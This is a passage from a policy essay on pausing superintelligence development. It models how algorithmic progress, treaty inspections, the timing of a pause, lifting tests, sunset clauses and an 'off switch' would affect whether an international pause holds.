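| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
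| 10 times | Epoch AI, as a possibility | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress are probably too high for a pause. MIRI's figures come from a period when developers could learn from ever stronger models, and companies may have tuned the later models to the benchmarks. During a pause, a rogue project would have no newer models to copy. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause cuts the computing power available for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed up progress.

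A steady yearly rate may be misleading too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that large training runs have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones have, so a project with a few dozen chips would probably catch up more slowly than the table suggests. It also attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, from an older kind of neural network to the transformer. A pause could therefore hold comfortably for years and then fail because of one discovery.

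A treaty's limits would have to tighten quickly. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If the same chips could do three times as much each year, those 16 could do after five years what about 3,900 could do at the start. Each reduction would bring more ordinary computer owners under inspection.

The countries that respect the pause also accumulate an overhang. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly improvement in computation per dollar at 1.3 times. With algorithms also improving threefold each year, the same budget would buy about 900 times as much effective computation after five years. If the pause slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, it would still buy 28 times as much. Whoever resumed first could then make a very large jump in a single training run, with little chance to notice problems along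 the way.

### How long rivals could keep each other honest

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. In the simplest version of the model, the country behind advances at a speed of a + δG, where a is its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower draws level after

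(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a) months

At first, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. It therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

If both countries stop advancing but keep buying chips, the visible gap between them stays the same while the leader has less and less time to discover a secret programme and respond. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. On that assumption, a follower that began cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7.

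Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both keep it, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month. If they find it within the available time of w months, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

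m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

But inspections reduce each government's payoff by 27m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each government than a race. Each will therefore accept an m of at most about 0.056. Both requirements can be met only while w is at least 6.9 months, and w falls below that after 18.9 months.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
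|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never worthwhile |

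The payoffs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. The standard for success is also rather low. At the start of the pause, inspectors would catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. Gan's payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the same paper's model of AI development gives 80 per cent. With the higher figure, the agreement works only between about the sixth and tenth months. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

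Carlsmith questions whether governments would be so tempted to cheat. He thinks the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best to cooperate if the others do. In his example, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if both countries go slowly and 50 per cent if one rushes ahead alone. Gan calculates payoffs on the assumption that cheating raises the risk only from 10 to 20 per cent. A government that thought cheating would raise the risk above 34 per cent would expect a payoff of less than 2.5 from cheating, and would keep the agreement even without inspections.

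This is encouraging if both governments believe superintelligence is dangerous and each knows the other believes it. But the temptation to break a pause would return if safety research reduced the risk, so the pause might become harder to keep just as it began to succeed.

In Gan's model, time runs out because computing power keeps growing. A treaty that also stopped the production of new chips would stop that growth, which is a strong argument for controlling factories as well as training runs. Algorithms would remain a problem, and they are much harder to inspect. Carlsmith fears that governments unable to verify one another's research would each assume the others were continuing in secret, and do the same.

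Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding a pause for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress is a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to holding one for decades. A pause of only a few years would rule out the plan Yudkowsky and Soares favour, which is to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, because Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. It would also rule out the 34-year wait that the timing rule gave on an impersonal view. In that example, the risk at launch would still be 18 per cent after five years.

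### When to use a short pause

If a pause can last only a year or so, it matters when it begins. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Gan uses the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Some of the danger comes from using a powerful system, and some from each advance to a stronger one.

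A month's delay is worth

mA − w

where A is the total danger still ahead, m is the proportion of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the present system for another month. At the start, A is large and w is tiny, so waiting is a bargain. By the sixteenth month, the current system is itself so dangerous, and so little danger remains ahead, that further delay at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good.

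Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its research computing to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
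| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 45 points | 48 points |

Pausing late is clearly better only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and much of what people learned earlier no longer applies, and even then by just three points. This is some evidence against Bostrom's preference for pausing once the finished system exists, since his model leaves out the danger of keeping that system while people study it. But Gan's figures for research productivity are guesses too, and a later pause could be better if productivity rises much more than threefold.

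Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a limit on delay. In the example, the ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise get ahead. Without any safety research, just keeping the final system in use would carry about 57 times the permitted danger. Research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take 17.2 months at 2.9 months per halving, even with all computing power devoted to it. Only 30 months are available, so the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

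One policy works if research is at least 69 per cent as productive. The developer spends a year on safety alone, then develops at the original speed. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of its chips for that development and can use the rest for more safety research. At 69 per cent productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and get nothing for the first two and a half years.

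The extra computing power, called overhang, makes the pause more useful in Gan's calculation. Gan finds that an early 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the developer would afterwards spend less time with each dangerous intermediate system. The calculation assumes that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a day or a month. If people need time to notice and correct mistakes, as seems likely, a faster advance would be more dangerous and the overhang could raise the risk.

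A country or company could also pause alone. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" if it stops only for as long as it can stay in front, and "dropping out of the race" if it accepts falling behind. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If the first country to finish can then protect everyone, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If the follower also goes on to finish, the pause lowers it only from 99 to 94 per cent.

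A poorly timed national rule could make things worse. When only the leader observes a monthly risk ceiling, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety research behind them.

### Who decides that the conditions hold

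Proposals for a pause differ most in how it would end. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the draft by Scher and colleagues both make the end depend on scientific consensus, and the Statement also requires strong public support. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions to manage it. Carlsmith prefers staged approvals, under which a developer may move to the next level of capability once it meets that level's safety standard.

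| Proposal | Can anyone meet the lifting test? | Who judges? | What if nobody decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Perhaps, but the threshold is vague | Nobody named | The prohibition continues |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Perhaps, after decades | Member governments | The treaty continues |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes, because the date will arrive | The calendar | The 20-year term runs out |
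| Staged approvals | Yes, for modest steps | A regulator | The next step stays prohibited |

The Statement's two conditions would be hard to apply, though a short public appeal can't be expected to have the detail of a treaty. Scientists usually reach consensus about things they can observe, but here they would have to agree about a system nobody had built. The public might also remain opposed after the scientists had agreed. Many European shoppers stayed wary of genetically modified food long after the main scientific bodies had concluded that approved varieties were as safe as conventional ones. Because there is no deadline and nobody is appointed to judge whether the conditions have been met, a disagreement would most likely leave the prohibition in place.

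Governments could judge whether the treaty's test had been met, but they would have to agree with one another. Suppose superintelligence has become safe, and each of five governments independently has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it. They would lift the pause 33 per cent of the time if all five had to consent, and 94 per cent of the time if a simple majority were enough. If superintelligence is still unsafe and each government has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, a majority would lift the pause by mistake about 6 per cent of the time, while five governments that all had to consent would almost never do so. Real governments influence one another, so they would make the same mistakes together more often than in this example.

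A fixed term removes the need to judge when to resume, but its expiry doesn't show that resuming is safe. If researchers solved alignment eight years into a twenty-year pause, waiting the other twelve would lead to deaths for no benefit. If they hadn't solved it by the end, companies would have had two decades to prepare for the day the prohibition ended. But a known end date does help against cheating. In Gan's model, a secret programme gains nothing if the scheduled restart comes before the programme could catch up.

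Staged approvals have the most realistic tests, because each test covers a system only slightly more advanced than those people have already studied. Under national regulation, a company could submit its evidence of safety to a neutral body without sharing its secrets with competitors, much as aircraft makers do. Carlsmith thinks this could work reasonably well within one country.

Sharing the evidence needed to lift a pause is much harder between rivals, because it might reveal algorithms that a secret programme needs. American and Chinese companies would each worry that the other country's inspectors would pass the algorithms on. The process for lifting a pause safely could therefore help someone to break it. Lifting a pause in small steps is also risky because the world might pass the point of no return on a step that looked no different from the last.

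However a pause is organised, the standard of safety can be too high. The background hazard is one reason not to hold out for formal proof, and Carlsmith adds that the right standard may change if unapproved projects are catching up. Suppose an approved system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another year of research would lower that to 8 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rogue project gets there first during the year, with a 50 per cent risk. Waiting then gives an average risk of

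0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 8% = 10.1%

so it is slightly better to proceed. A rule that required a risk below 1 per cent would keep the careful developer waiting while the reckless one caught up.

This reasoning is dangerous because any company in a race can misuse it by claiming that its rivals are more reckless. A regulator would need its own evidence about the rogue project before accepting the argument.

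### Sunset clauses and renewal votes

A sunset clause ends a pause on a set date unless its members renew it. Carlsmith mentions such clauses as a way to stop the institutions behind a pause from becoming entrenched. They make a pause less likely to become permanent but more likely to lapse.

In the earlier worked example, whether to accept that exchange depends on p, the chance that building now would go well. A pause that becomes permanent loses 60p points compared with one that works. A lapse into a hurried build, a third less likely to succeed than building now, loses 40 − 6.7p. The two losses are equal when p is 60 per cent, and below that the lapse loses more.

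Below that, a lapse is worse than permanence. A planner who puts the chance of success at 30 per cent loses 18 points if the pause becomes permanent and 38 if it lapses. For that planner, a sunset clause must remove at least 2.1 percentage points of permanence risk for every point of lapse risk it adds. For someone at 80 per cent, 0.7 points is enough. Optimists about building should therefore insist on sunset clauses and pessimists should resist them, even if they agree entirely about how treaties behave.

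Renewal votes are a compromise, but their effect depends on the voting rule. A single election could end the pause if one government can block renewal, while governments may extend it out of habit if a bare majority is enough. If votes take place every five years and each has a 90 per cent chance of renewing the pause, it has a 73 per cent chance of lasting more than 15 years, but only a 39 per cent chance of lasting more than 45.

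The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. They have also held review conferences about every five years. Several ended without an agreed statement, but the treaty stayed in force. Because a treaty continues even when a review of this kind fails, such reviews don't risk letting it lapse, but they also do little to keep it from becoming permanent.

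A better arrangement might separate the two decisions. The prohibition would stay in force by default, but every few years a standing body would have to publish an assessment of the remaining risk and how fast research was reducing it. If progress had stopped, governments would have to vote on either changing the research programme or loosening the limits. They could still choose badly, but they could no longer extend the pause without explaining what they were waiting for.

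Continued safety research helps against both failures because it brings the world closer to meeting the test for lifting the pause and, in Gan's model, gives governments more reason to keep the agreement. However, this research needs fairly capable AI systems, and the people who study them may find better algorithms that advance capabilities despite the pause. A very strict pause avoids this problem but may leave safety researchers with no useful systems to study.

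### Buying the ability to pause

Governments could build the means to stop AI development before deciding whether to use them. MIRI wants a halt, but proposes building this "off switch" first if a halt isn't yet politically possible. People who disagree about the danger might still agree that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. MIRI imagines that a serious accident could lead to a short emergency pause, during which governments would prepare a longer one. It also warns that the first serious accident might be the fatal one.

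An off switch would give governments an option, in the economic sense. In the base example, with a 60 per cent chance of success, a safety test that is right 80 per cent of the time was worth 5.6 points. Governments get that gain only if they can stop after a warning, so the off switch is also worth 5.6 points. If they had only an even chance of finishing the switch before the warning came, it would be worth 2.8 points.

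Enforcing a pause means paying for inspectors, monitored data centres and secure ways of checking what chips are doing. At the start of Gan's game, each government gains 1.5 points from the agreement, and inspections use up 0.86 of them. By the eighteenth month, inspections use up nearly all of the gain. Nobody knows how well these invented units match a real budget. Some measures would also be politically difficult. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centres where their rivals could attack them if the agreement broke down, which few defence ministries would welcome.

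Waiting to set up a pause could make it harder to enforce. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so governments have only a few places to watch. MIRI notes that controlling chips would be a much less promising approach if the supply chain expanded first. Every year of algorithmic progress also lowers the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss.

The option has a further drawback if governments might misuse it. In the same example, the test gives a reassuring result in 56 per cent of cases, and in those cases superintelligence is worth 86 on average, 46 more than never building it. If officials with an off switch would permanently block superintelligence in more than about 22 per cent of those cases, the planner would be better off without the switch.
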